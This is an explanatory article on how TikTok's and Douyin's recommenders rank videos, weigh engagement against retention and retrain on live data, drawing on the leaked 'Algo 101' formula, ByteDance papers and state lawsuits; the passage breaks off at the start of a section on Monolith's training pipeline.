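# TikTok's recommendation objective and real-time online training

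## How a short-video recommender works

TikTok is an app for watching and posting short videos. Its main screen, the For You feed, is an endless sequence of full-screen videos that the user swipes through. The videos come from a recommender, software that selects a few items for each person from a stock too large to browse. Facebook and Twitter long filled their feeds mainly with posts from friends and followed accounts. In Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the political scientist Joshua Tucker pointed out that TikTok offered users clips from strangers from the start, which gave its recommender far more material to try out on each of them.

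ByteDance, a Beijing technology company, created TikTok and also runs Douyin, the sister app it launched in China in 2016. By 2021 TikTok had more than a billion monthly users. A joint venture with mostly American owners has operated the app in the United States since January 2026.

The feed depends on a model that learns from users' reactions. ByteDance has published a system, Monolith, that can update such a model with those reactions within minutes. Whether this speed gives a recommender more power over its users depends on what the model learns to do and how one defines power.

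### From request to reaction

When a user opens TikTok, her phone requests videos from the company's servers, which must respond almost immediately. The servers cannot examine every clip on the platform in detail, so they start with candidate retrieval, which uses quick, rough methods to produce a shortlist. Typical methods look for clips similar to those she finished recently, clips from creators she follows, and clips popular in her country. TikTok's moderators can also bar a clip from recommendation without deleting it.

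For each video on the shortlist, the ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment or share, and how many seconds she will watch. Its inputs, called features, include her past interactions, the video's captions, sounds and hashtags, and settings such as language and location. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which ByteDance presented the system of that name, describes a production model with a separate branch for each kind of behaviour it predicts.

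The system ranks the shortlisted videos by multiplying each predicted reaction by a value weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that reaction, and adding up the results. An internal TikTok document that reached The New York Times in 2021 contained a formula of this type. Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the model predicts 40 seconds of watching and a 5% chance of a like for a prank clip, and 25 seconds and an 8% chance for a baking lesson. If a second is worth 1 point and a like 100, the prank clip ranks higher, with 45 points to 33. If a like is worth 600 points instead, the baking lesson ranks higher, with 73 points to 70.

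The videos with the highest scores may be near-copies of one another, so many recommenders re-order the list before showing it. According to Popular Science, TikTok's engineers worried that a user who saw only one type of video would get bored and leave. They proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags and considered mixing in clips that a user would not ordinarily see. This variety was meant to serve their ultimate aim of keeping people in the app longer and getting them to come back.

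As the clip plays, the app logs what happens. The user has to act to like a clip, and she usually doesn't, but the app can record watch time for every viewing, even one she cuts short after a second. Watch time is therefore a rich signal of interest, but it is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is actually wanted. Guillaume Chaslot, a data scientist who reviewed a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok, observed that a clip can make people click and watch without being the one they enjoy most.

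### How the reaction changes the model

The logged reaction becomes a label, the outcome that the model should have predicted. If the user liked the baking lesson, the label for "like" is 1; otherwise it is 0. Software joins the label to the features the model used to rank the clip, and the pair forms one training example.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions were. A common loss for yes-or-no reactions is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model predicted a 5% chance of a like and the user likes the clip, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.7 if it had predicted 50%. Each example shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

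Many of those parameters are embeddings. An embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents a user, a video or another identifier, and training tends to give similar lists to videos that appeal to the same people. Engineers call embeddings sparse parameters because a recommender holds an enormous number of them, but a single reaction involves only the few that belong to that user, that video and its other identifiers. Dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that turns embeddings into predictions, and every prediction uses them. Liu and colleagues report that sparse parameters account for most of the size of ByteDance's models.

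A company can run this training in two ways. In batch training, it stores the examples, trains the model on them and then deploys it. In online training, the model keeps learning from examples as they arrive, and the system regularly copies the new parameters to the model that serves users. The time between copies is called the sync interval. Monolith supports both methods and copies newly trained embeddings to the serving model at intervals of minutes.

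A feed can adapt quickly to a user without online training. The clips she has just watched can be input features, so a model whose parameters are a week old can still respond to her last swipe. If she lingers on three dog videos and the feed fills with dogs, the cause may be the new input rather than any change to the parameters. An outside observer therefore cannot tell from a feed's quick adaptation alone how often the company updates the model.

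Engineers have two standard ways to check whether a change to a model has helped. The first is to measure AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example, such as a clip the user liked, above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The second is an A/B test, which randomly splits live users into a group that gets the change and a control group that doesn't, then compares what the two groups do. A company can also combine the two methods by comparing the AUC of two models on live traffic.

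### Who retrains the American model

In the United States, the training of TikTok's recommender has become a national security issue. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the American app or face a ban, out of concern that the Chinese government could use the algorithm to influence what Americans see. In September 2025, President Trump approved a divestiture plan by executive order. One of its terms, quoted in a letter from Senator Markey's office, required American "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor every recommendation model that uses American users' data.

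The new operator, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, started in January 2026. Its owners set out the terms in Silver Lake's press release, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle hold 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, which makes it the largest single shareholder, as TikTok's chief executive had told staff in a memo covered in Yicai's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. The venture controls content moderation and the security of American data, while TikTok's global business retains e-commerce, advertising and marketing. ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis summarised by Legis1, a site covering Congress.

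The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" that copy on American users' data. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would use only American data, but the press release does not contain the word "only". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, said TikTok had already been retraining its recommender on American data before the ownership changed.

It is hard to establish how far the retraining has progressed. On 6 March 2026 the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. In a letter of 29 May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that the venture had published no timetable or status report. He asked whether the retraining would cover the whole core system or only parts of it, whether it would use data on users' behaviour or only their profile data, and when the new models would go into service.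 On 16 July the Justice Department issued an opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), that allows federal agencies to let staff install the app. In it, government lawyers wrote that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but their evidence was the general counsel's March letter, which describes work still under way.

If the American model trains online, its retraining will continue indefinitely. More important for the feed, retraining on different data changes the model's parameters but not its loss or value weights, unless someone edits those too. The investors did not promise such an edit in January. An American model with ByteDance's old objective would learn American users' habits but still be optimized for the same things as before.

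### Short and long horizons

The quantities in a recommender's training loss determine what it is optimized for. A myopic recommender is trained only to predict or increase the user's immediate reaction to the next item, while a long-horizon recommender is trained to increase a total over many future interactions. Long-horizon training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time.

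Suppose that the user in the earlier example would watch the prank clip for 40 seconds, watch other clips for another minute, and then close the app. She would watch the baking lesson for only 25 seconds, but it is the first of a series, and she would watch 300 seconds more over that evening and the next. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example counts only watch time.

For a myopic model, the loss might be the squared difference between predicted and actual seconds watched on the clip just shown. If the model predicted 38 seconds for the prank and she watched 40, the loss is 4, whatever she does afterwards. The 300 seconds she watches after the baking lesson are used as labels for other clips and don't count towards the lesson. So the model compares 40 seconds for the prank with 25 for the lesson and ranks the prank first.

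A long-horizon recommender learns to increase a sum instead:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the clip on screen, r₂ the reward from the next one, and so on, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 1, the prank is worth 100 seconds and the baking lesson 325, so the baking lesson now ranks higher. With γ at 0, only r₁ counts and the recommender is myopic again.

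The myopic model in this example would still have chosen the prank even if it had predicted the watch time of both clips to the exact second. Newer parameters can make the estimates of 40 and 25 more accurate, but they do not add the 300 to the loss. People can partly compensate, for instance by raising the value weight of a reaction that they have found to correlate with return visits.

A longer horizon does not make a recommender act in the user's interest either. The sum it maximises grows by the same amount whether she comes back because she is learning to bake or because she has picked up a habit she would rather not have. A long-horizon loss rewards choosing clips that turn her into someone who watches more. A myopic loss does not reward this, although the clips chosen under it may still change her.

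### What "stronger" could mean

The central question is whether updating a myopic recommender every few minutes makes it better at moving users towards its target. This question is about the recommender as an effective optimizer, a system judged by how far it moves a quantity in a given time, whether or not anything inside it represents that aim. "Better" can refer to three quantities, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

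Prediction accuracy is the easiest to measure. An engineer can train one model with a short sync interval and another with a long one, then compare their AUC on reactions that neither has trained on yet. The comparison can use stored data, without showing anyone a video. But a higher AUC may not change the feed, because the model may have improved mostly on videos that score too low to appear.

Watch time and return visits are closer to what the company wants, but measuring them requires an A/B test on live users. A few days may be enough for watch time, while retention, whether people come back on later days, takes longer to measure. Even a clear gain would not show how the recommender produced it. For example, a recommender that finds baking clips sooner will keep a keen baker watching for longer without making her more interested in baking.

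Change in what users later want is the hardest of the three to measure. Viewing history is not enough, because users can only watch what the feed offers, so a month of prank videos may reflect a user's taste or the recommender's selections. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to a feed with fast or slow updates, wait some months, and then let both groups choose from the same set of videos, picked by neither recommender. If the groups' choices differed, the speed of updating would have changed what they wanted. This could happen even if faster updates increased neither accuracy nor watch time.

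## The leaked ranking formula

On 5 December 2021 Ben Smith, then media columnist at The New York Times, described an internal TikTok document headed "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing produced it, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. TikTok spokeswoman Hilary McQuaide confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was meant to explain the algorithm to employees without technical training. The employee who leaked it was disturbed that TikTok was showing people videos that could encourage self-harm.

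The Times redrew the document's diagrams but did not publish the document itself. Gizmodo looked for a copy and found none, so most outsiders know "Algo 101" only through quotations and summaries. However, Zeyi Yang, a reporter at the technology site Protocol, pointed out that a nearly identical document, "Guide to a Certain Video APP's Recommendation (Algorithm)", had already appeared on several Chinese platforms that January. The guide did not name the app, but its list of competitors included Toutiao, Kuaishou and Weibo and left out Douyin, the most obvious one. Its formula and explanation of the formula matched those in the leaked document word for word.

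Smith also found that the document referred TikTok's staff to a launch procedure for Douyin's recommendation strategy, which ByteDance used for both apps. Douyin's later publications about its ranking are therefore useful evidence about TikTok too, although the two systems may have diverged after 2021.

### The four terms

In simplified form, the score of a video for a particular user is:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

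The Times printed the formula without defining its terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the natural reading, in which P is a predicted probability and E is an estimated amount, both from the ranking model, and V is the value weight.

P(like) and P(comment) are the probabilities that this user will like the video and that she will comment on it. E(playtime) is the average number of seconds she is expected to watch. If she is equally likely to leave after 2 seconds or 22, E(playtime) is 12 seconds. P(play) is the probability that she plays the video at all. Since videos in the feed start automatically, the engineers may have meant the probability that she watches for longer than some minimum time.

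The weights convert these quantities into points. V(like) is the number of points per like and V(playtime) the number per second watched, so the score is the expected number of points from showing the video. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, so doubling all four would double every score and leave the feed unchanged.

Retraining can change the P and E terms but not the V terms. Kastrenakes (2021), in *TikTok considers monetization and creator retention in judging recommendation algorithm*, also took the unexplained variables to mean that TikTok values some interactions more than others, and noted the engineers' warning that the formula was "highly simplified". The production system almost certainly predicts more than four reactions.

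### Two videos, two sets of weights

Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, a second of watching 1 and a play 1. These weights are invented, and so are the predictions below for two videos competing for the same place in a feed.

| Reaction | Weight | Video A: prediction | Video A: points | Video B: prediction | Video B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
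| Comment | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Watch time | 1 per second | 12 s | 12.0 | 7 s | 7.0 |
| Play | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 13.6 | | 10.2 |

Video A's 5% chance of a like is close to the app's average ratio of hearts to views, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce*. The user is four times as likely to like video B and twice as likely to comment on it, but A still ranks first because 12 of its 13.6 points come from watch time.

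If V(like) rises to 50 and nothing else changes, video A scores 15.6 and video B scores 18.2, so B ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on the undisclosed weights, and it flips when a like is worth about 33 seconds of watching. Below that ratio, the video the user is expected to watch longer ranks first, and above it, the one she is more likely to like does.

A more accurate prediction changes the feed's order only if it shifts a video's score enough to overtake another's, and the gap between scores depends partly on the weights. Under the first set of weights, if a freshly updated model predicts that the user would watch video B for 9 seconds instead of 7, B's score rises to 12.2, but A still ranks first. B overtakes A only if its predicted watch time exceeds 10.4 seconds.

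### Daily users and four kinds of value

*The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) quotes an extract from Protocol's newsletter, which reported that the engineers' "ultimate goal" in awarding points was to increase daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. TikTok pursued this goal through retention and the total time a user spends in the app each time she opens it.

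A flowchart in the document connected these aims to the feed. In it, retention and time spent drive daily use, and both depend on interactions, such as likes and comments, and on video quality. The engineers judged "creation quality" by how often creators publish, whether they stay on the platform and whether they make money.

When Kastrenakes asked about that last item, the TikTok spokesperson Jamie Favazza said that creators' earnings were not an input to the algorithm but an outcome of optimizing for users' satisfaction. The flowchart is compatible with her answer, since it could describe the business rather than the software. It does show that the engineers were considering more than the viewer's immediate behavior.

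TikTok sorted its objectives into user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The press reports name these categories but don't explain how to calculate them. The simplified score fits user value best, since all its terms describe how one user will react to one video. It has no term for whether the user returns the next day, which would belong to long-term user value, or for whether the video's creator will post again. TikTok could still serve those aims through the weights, for example by raising V(comment) if comments encourage creators to post.

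The document contains a long-term goal and a short-term score. An engineer at TikTok may have cared mainly about daily active users, but the formula published in the press ranks videos by what users do while each one is on screen.

### Corrections against boredom

The engineers warned that a user who kept getting one kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". Closing the app is not among the four reactions in the formula, so a video's score does not include the minutes TikTok loses when a user leaves. The score may still reflect some of the boredom, because the model's inputs can include the clips a user has just watched, which may lower its estimate for the next one.

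The engineers therefore suggested adjustments to the basic score. One was the daily limit on tags that Popular Science reported. *What Makes TikTok Tick* also mentions a penalty for videos in a category that the user has already watched that day. The size of the penalty is unknown, but if it took 4 points off video A in the first example, A would fall to 9.6 and B, with 10.2, would rank first. With another adjustment, the "forced recommendation", TikTok inserts something new even though the user's record gives little reason to expect that she will like it.

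Another suggested adjustment works in the opposite direction, raising the score of videos by creators the user has watched before, on the theory that she is more likely to engage with them again. The engineers wanted to bring back familiar creators while varying the subjects.

They also penalised videos that ask viewers to like them. Such requests can draw likes from people who enjoyed the video no more than any other, which makes likes a worse measure of interest. The watch-time term has a similar weakness because creators can keep people watching by promising a surprise at the end, but the press reports mention no penalty for this.

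Variety can also protect users, for example by keeping them from spending an evening on videos about self-harm. But a rule that TikTok designs to prevent boredom won't necessarily add variety when a distressed user is not bored.

### Addiction or ordinary engineering

Two computer scientists read the document for The New York Times and interpreted it differently. Guillaume Chaslot concluded that watch time was the key to the system, and that TikTok's algorithm was designed to get people addicted rather than give them what they really wanted. Julian McAuley, of the University of California San Diego, called the recommendation engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge volumes of data, highly engaged users and a setting in which people are happy to let software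 choose for them.

Chaslot was talking about the ranking formula's goal and McAuley about its method, and an ordinary method can be used for a harmful goal.

The document's stated aims give good support to Chaslot's claim about watch time, since the engineers named time spent as one of the two quantities they wanted to increase. The formula alone does not establish the claim, because in the example above watch time decides the order when a like is worth 10 points but not when it is worth 50. Earlier in 2021, reporters at The Wall Street Journal had concluded from an experiment with more than 100 automated accounts that TikTok gave the most weight to viewing time, repeat viewings and pauses. But their evidence concerned the signals TikTok uses to infer a user's interests. Lingering on a video could be the best clue to what someone likes even if the company placed a low value on each second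 of watching.

His claim about addiction goes further than the document supports. The document shows that TikTok intends to increase time in the app, but it doesn't measure the app's effect on people. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* makes the same mistake when it equates pursuing retention and time spent with keeping everyone scrolling compulsively. Compulsive and contented users both count toward TikTok's headline goal of more daily active users.

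McAuley acknowledged that the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions, so he could judge the general approach but not how TikTok computes P and E. His explanation is still plausible, partly because TikTok's videos are short. In an hour, a person can react to 240 clips of 15 seconds each but finish only six ten-minute videos.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay also places TikTok's advantage outside the algorithm, in the design of the app. Even a good recommender is often wrong. On YouTube, a user who gets a bad recommendation has to go back and look for another video, while on TikTok they can swipe past it so quickly that they barely notice it. If this is right, TikTok's recommender seems better than it is partly because the app makes bad recommendations easy to skip.

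### What TikTok tells its users

Before the leak, TikTok had publicly described the feed in a June 2020 post of about 1,500 words, which Tech Brew's *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System* (2020) called the first inside look at the algorithm. TikTok said that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest and that being in the same country as the creator is a weak one. A creator's follower count is not a direct factor. The feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row with the same creator or sound.

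In the 2020 post, TikTok uses "weight" to mean how strongly a past action, such as finishing a long video, indicates a user's interests. This weight helps predict what the user will do next. V in the leaked formula is instead the value TikTok places on a possible future action, so V(like) is the number of points assigned to a like that has not happened yet. V therefore reflects which actions the company wants from the user, and the post gives no information about it.

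A later page, *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, comes much closer to the leak. There TikTok explains that it predicts the likelihood of several interactions and combines the predictions into one overall score for each video. Its list of predictions is longer than the one in "Algo 101":

- liking, sharing or commenting on the video, or adding it to favourites
- following the author or visiting the author's profile
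- finishing or skipping the video, or watching for a certain amount of time
- tapping the soundtrack
- marking the video as "Not Interested"

Some of these reactions suggest that the viewer disliked the video, so a sensible formula would give them negative weights. After ranking, a similarity check replaces videos that are too similar to the ones next to them, for example because they share a sound.

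The page and the leaked document differ most in how they interpret the score. TikTok tells users that a higher score means a closer match to their preferences, and that it ranks videos by how likely they are to enjoy them. The engineers told their colleagues that the aim was more daily users, through retention and time spent. Neither of TikTok's public explanations mentions these goals. Under the first set of weights in the example, the video that the user is four times as likely to like ranks second, so "match to your preferences" is accurate only if watch time is a good measure of preference.

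Explanations of individual recommendations have not filled the gap. In December 2022 TikTok (2022) announced a "Why this video" button, which gives reasons such as the user's past interactions. According to ISD's *Towards transparent recommender systems*, researchers reported in 2024 that some of these reasons were false. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" to an account that had never posted a comment.

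### Douyin publishes the same recipe

Douyin, the Chinese app, has been more forthcoming about the formula. On 30 March 2025 its president, Han Shangyou, announced a website called the Douyin Safety and Trust Center, TechNode reported in *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). Douyin acted under pressure, as China's internet regulator had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms some months earlier, Feng noted in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

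Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025), which draws on Douyin's own article, gives Douyin's "recommendation priority formula", in which a video's priority equals the predicted probability of an action multiplied by that action's value weight. This is one term of the leaked formula, and the system combines such terms over many actions. Douyin confirmed that an action's value can be negative. Its list of actions includes some that happen later, such as returning to a saved video or searching for related material. So at least one ByteDance app ranks videos partly by what users are predicted to do after viewing, although a later search is a poor measure of whether the user benefits.

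Douyin also explained why it stopped relying on a single measure. When most of its clips lasted 15 seconds, it ranked them mainly by completion rate, the share of viewers who watch to the end. This puts longer videos at a disadvantage. Suppose that 80% of viewers finish a 15-second joke and 20% finish a three-minute cooking lesson, with average watch times of 13 and 60 seconds. Ranking by completion rate puts the joke first, while ranking by watch time puts the lesson first. The facts about the viewers alone don't determine which order is better. Douyin responded by predicting many reactions and weighting them, so the order depends on the weights it chooses.

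*Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, Cognitive Technology Team's English digest of Douyin's article, lists creators' earnings and the health of the "ecosystem" among the factors in the value calculation. If the digest is accurate, Douyin's scoring includes a consideration that Favazza said was not an input at TikTok. The two companies' statements could both be true, since they were made more than three years apart and concern different apps.

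Douyin added that its system updates at "minute level", which could refer to new parameters or only to new inputs. In the passage that Feng quotes, the company described the algorithm as finding correlations between users' behaviour and features of the content, "rather than understanding the content itself". It gave this as a reason for having moderators and other safeguards.

MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reported in August that Beijing's internet regulator had ordered platforms to publish the aims and workings of their algorithms, with Douyin in the first batch. In March 2026, Douyin opened an interactive demonstration of its algorithm, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu covered in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* (2026). Visitors can watch a "two-tower" model retrieve candidate videos. One neural network produces an embedding of the user,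 another produces one for each video, and the system looks for videos whose embeddings match the user's. A second model, Wide & Deep, then scores the candidates. It combines memorised links between particular features with a neural network that generalises to new combinations. Dragging a slider adds random noise to the ranking, which makes the recommended list more varied.

The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but its user and her scores are fictional. In these accounts, neither TikTok nor Douyin has disclosed the actual value weights, the size of the penalties for repetition, or whether the weights differ between countries or between teenagers and adults. The marketing-software company Hootsuite tells its customers that TikTok has not confirmed any point system and that the exact weighting is proprietary. Marketers publish charts that rank watch time and shares at the top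 and likes further down, but these are estimates based on TikTok's general statements and on how videos perform.

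## How retention enters the objective

The leaked formula scores a video by the user's likely reactions while it is on screen, but TikTok's engineers also wanted her to open the app again the next day. That is hard to score for one video. If she watches 80 videos tonight and comes back tomorrow, the log doesn't show which of the 80 brought her back, or whether any did. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems at Kuaishou, a Chinese competitor of Douyin. The retention signal arrives hours or days late, and it varies with weekends and outside events.

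People at the company can still steer the feed towards return visits by choosing which reactions to predict, how much weight to give each one, and which new models to launch.

### Predicting a return visit

Most of the reactions named in ByteDance's papers happen within minutes of the video. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (2025) describes the models that shortlist videos for Douyin. It gives daily active users as the aim, but the models predict reactions such as how long a user stays on a video, whether she finishes it and how long she spends in the comments. Some of these reactions may predict retention better than others. For example, someone who reads comments for a minute may be more attached to the app than someone who lets a video play.

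Some reactions come later, such as returning to a saved video, which is on Douyin's public list of predicted actions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a Pinterest paper, mentions earlier research that used this behaviour as an extra training target for retention.

A company can also predict whether users will return and add that prediction to the formula. *Can psychological heuristics enable long term optimization* describes an experiment in which Facebook did this for Reels, its short-video feed. The researchers used the peak–end rule, the psychological finding that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. They identified those moments in each session, trained a model to predict retention from them, and added its prediction to the ranking score. Daily active users and the number of sessions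 both rose.

### Tuning the weights

Users' reactions provide labels for the model's predictions, but no label exists for how much a like is worth compared with a second of watching. *UMRE* (2025), a paper on combining predictions, notes that companies often get around this by treating watch time or a similar quantity as the only measure of success.

ByteDance has not disclosed how it sets its weights, so this example is invented. Of the two videos from the previous section, the user would watch A for longer but is more likely to like B. A ranks first when V(like) is 10, but raising it to 50 puts B first.

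1. Engineers randomly split two million users into two groups for 60 days. One group's feed uses a V(like) of 10 and the other's uses 50. Both use the same ranking model.
2. The second group sees more videos like B.
3. The first group opens the app on an average of 40.00 days and watches for 60.0 minutes on each. The second opens it on 40.04 days and watches for 59.9 minutes.
4. The higher weight has raised active days by 0.1%, but total watch time has fallen slightly, from 2,400 minutes per person to about 2,398. Engineers who care most about daily users keep the weight of 50.
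5. They then test 40 and 60 to see whether either does better.

The ranking model still predicts 12 seconds of watching for video A and 7 for video B, and it has learned nothing about return visits from this. The weight contains what the engineers found out about retention.

Software can automate the search for weights. Cai and colleagues say the cross-entropy method is widely used for this. A program tries many random sets of weights, keeps the best and draws new ones near those. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) criticises such searches for usually giving every user the same weights and for judging the weights by immediate results. A search can instead measure success by active days, but then each trial takes weeks.

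YouTube has replaced the hand-built formula with a learned one. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes short-term predictions as inputs and learns to order videos for long-term satisfaction. The system still depends on human judgement, because someone has to define satisfaction. Similarly, *DCEO* (2026), a paper on e-commerce search, says that other recent methods learn how to combine predictions but still rely on hand-built rewards for satisfaction and retention.

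### Choosing which models to launch

ByteDance's clearest published use of retention is in its A/B tests. *AdaF^2M^2* (2025), a ByteDance paper on how models use their input features, names active days (the number of days users open the app) and duration (the time they spend in it) as the two main measures. On average, ByteDance's production algorithms improve active days by about 0.05% and duration by about 0.1%.

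Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RankMixer*, report much larger gains on Douyin's main feed. They replaced the 16-million-parameter dense part of a ranking model with one that had about a billion parameters. AUC for predicting which videos users would finish and which they would quickly skip rose by 0.7%. In an eight-month live test, active days, which the team uses as a proxy for growth in daily active users, rose by 0.29%, and duration rose by 1.08%.

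A 0.29% gain would mean about one extra day of use every 17 months for someone who opens Douyin on 20 days a month. It would add 290,000 people for every 100 million average daily users. The gain was 1.74% among the least active users and only 0.14% among the most active, who have fewer days left to add. The effect was still growing after eight months, so a two-week test would have missed part of it.

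Better prediction of immediate reactions therefore went together with more return visits, but the improvement came from a larger model, not from faster updates.

ByteDance has tested other models in the same way. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) describes a Douyin model that can use up to 10,000 of a user's past interactions to predict whether they will finish a video, skip it or click through to the creator's page. *MSN* (2026) tests a larger model in Douyin's search. ByteDance uses different measures where it sells something. *LONGER* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) describes a successor to RankMixer for advertising, shopping and live streaming.

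| Work | Where ByteDance tested it | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| *AdaF^2M^2* | Ranking in Douyin Group apps | Active days +0.21%, duration +0.44% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Douyin feed, eight months | Active days +0.29%, duration +1.08% |
| *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* | Douyin feed, one month | 30-day activeness +0.12%, time in app +0.93% |
| *MSN* | Douyin search | Active days +0.05% |
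| *LONGER* | Douyin advertising and shopping | Advertiser value +1.2% to +2.2%, orders per user +4.6% to +7.9% |
| *TokenMixer-Large* | Douyin live-stream shopping | Orders +1.66% |

Companies tend to publish their successes, so these figures are weak evidence about a typical experiment, but they do show what ByteDance counts as success on the feed. If the company launched 50 models that each added 0.05% to active days, and the gains compounded, users would open the app on 2.5% more days, even if every model had trained only on immediate reactions.

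ByteDance does not appear to have published a ranking system that trains directly on retention, although it may use one. Kuaishou has published one. Each time a user's phone requests videos, a reinforcement-learning model chooses eight value weights for that request. The system applies them to predictions such as watch time and likes, then shows the six highest-scoring videos. The model learns to minimise T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …, where T₁ is the time between the end of this session and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and γ is 0.95. It also gets some reward for immediate watch time and interactions. In a simulation of a simpler version, raising γ from 0 to 0.9, so that later sessions counted too, cut the average time to return from 2.00 to 1.96 days. Cai and colleagues then tested the full system on live users against weights found by the cross-entropy method. After about 100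 days, it had raised daily active users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and the frequency of opening the app by 0.45%. The apps and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison, but these gains are not obviously larger than those ByteDance got from better predictions.

### The Kentucky documents

ByteDance's papers are about Douyin. Some evidence about TikTok itself became public by accident in October 2024, when 14 attorneys general sued the company. Kentucky's office had blacked out parts of its complaint, but the reporter Sylvia Goodman found she could read them by copying the text into a new document (Louisville Public Media, *Kentucky's TikTok lawsuit revealed executives knew about app's effect on teens*, 2024). A judge then sealed the complaint. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported on the blacked-out passages in *States probed TikTok for years*. The passages are mostly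 the state's summaries of TikTok's studies and messages.

The complaint alleges that TikTok had a concept of a "habit moment", which a user reaches by watching at least 260 videos in the first week with an account. Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the complaint also alleges TikTok shared this finding in presentations about increasing retention. Such a threshold could be useful for tuning, because staff can check whether users have reached it after a week instead of waiting months to see who stays.

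MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* reported a stronger claim by the state's lawyers, who alleged that an average user is likely to become "addicted" in under 35 minutes. That is roughly how long it takes to watch 260 videos of eight seconds each. At 30 seconds a video, it would take more than two hours, and TikTok's threshold applies to a whole week, not one sitting. The threshold also doesn't establish that watching 260 videos causes a habit, since people who already enjoy the app are likely to watch more in their first week and to stay longer.

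The complaint also reports an experiment on a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. Their average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day. The public knows this result only through the state's account. In the documents, a project manager says "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee says the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

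Kentucky alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool only on condition that it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics". It also alleges that the company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. If this is accurate, TikTok used its engagement measures to limit a safety feature as well as to improve the feed.

TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits and the removal of suspected underage users. In a separate case, a less redacted Massachusetts complaint of February 2025 alleges that TikTok's internal metrics assign teenagers the highest "Life Time Value", according to Hunton's *Massachusetts AG unveils internal TikTok documents in lawsuit alleging child addiction strategies*.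 That metric would measure users' long-term worth to the business, but we can't tell from the allegation whether the recommender uses it.

### How far "myopic" applies

The models in ByteDance's papers that predict finishes and skips can fairly be called myopic, but the term doesn't fit the company's whole process well, because people there compare models by how often users come back and can adjust the weights to make users return more often.

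This process is still cruder than a long-horizon recommender. In the earlier example, a baking lesson brought a user back for the rest of the series. If people often save such lessons, and an A/B test shows more return visits when saves have a higher weight, engineers would raise that weight and lessons would move up in many people's feeds. But the test compares averages across large groups, so it would not show that this user will come back for the second lesson.

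The process is also slow. The published retention tests lasted one to eight months, and a shorter sync interval would not reduce the time engineers have to wait to learn whether a new weight or model brings people back.

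## How ByteDance's Monolith system trains on live data

ByteDance built Monolith so that a recommendation model can learn from a like within minutes, though engineers may still wait months to find out whether a new model brings people back. Liu and colleagues justify the effort by concept drift, the tendency of patterns in data to change over time. They write that images and language barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. If a model was last trained on a user's behaviour a week ago, its predictions may reflect tastes the user no longer has.

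### From a like to a changed recommendation

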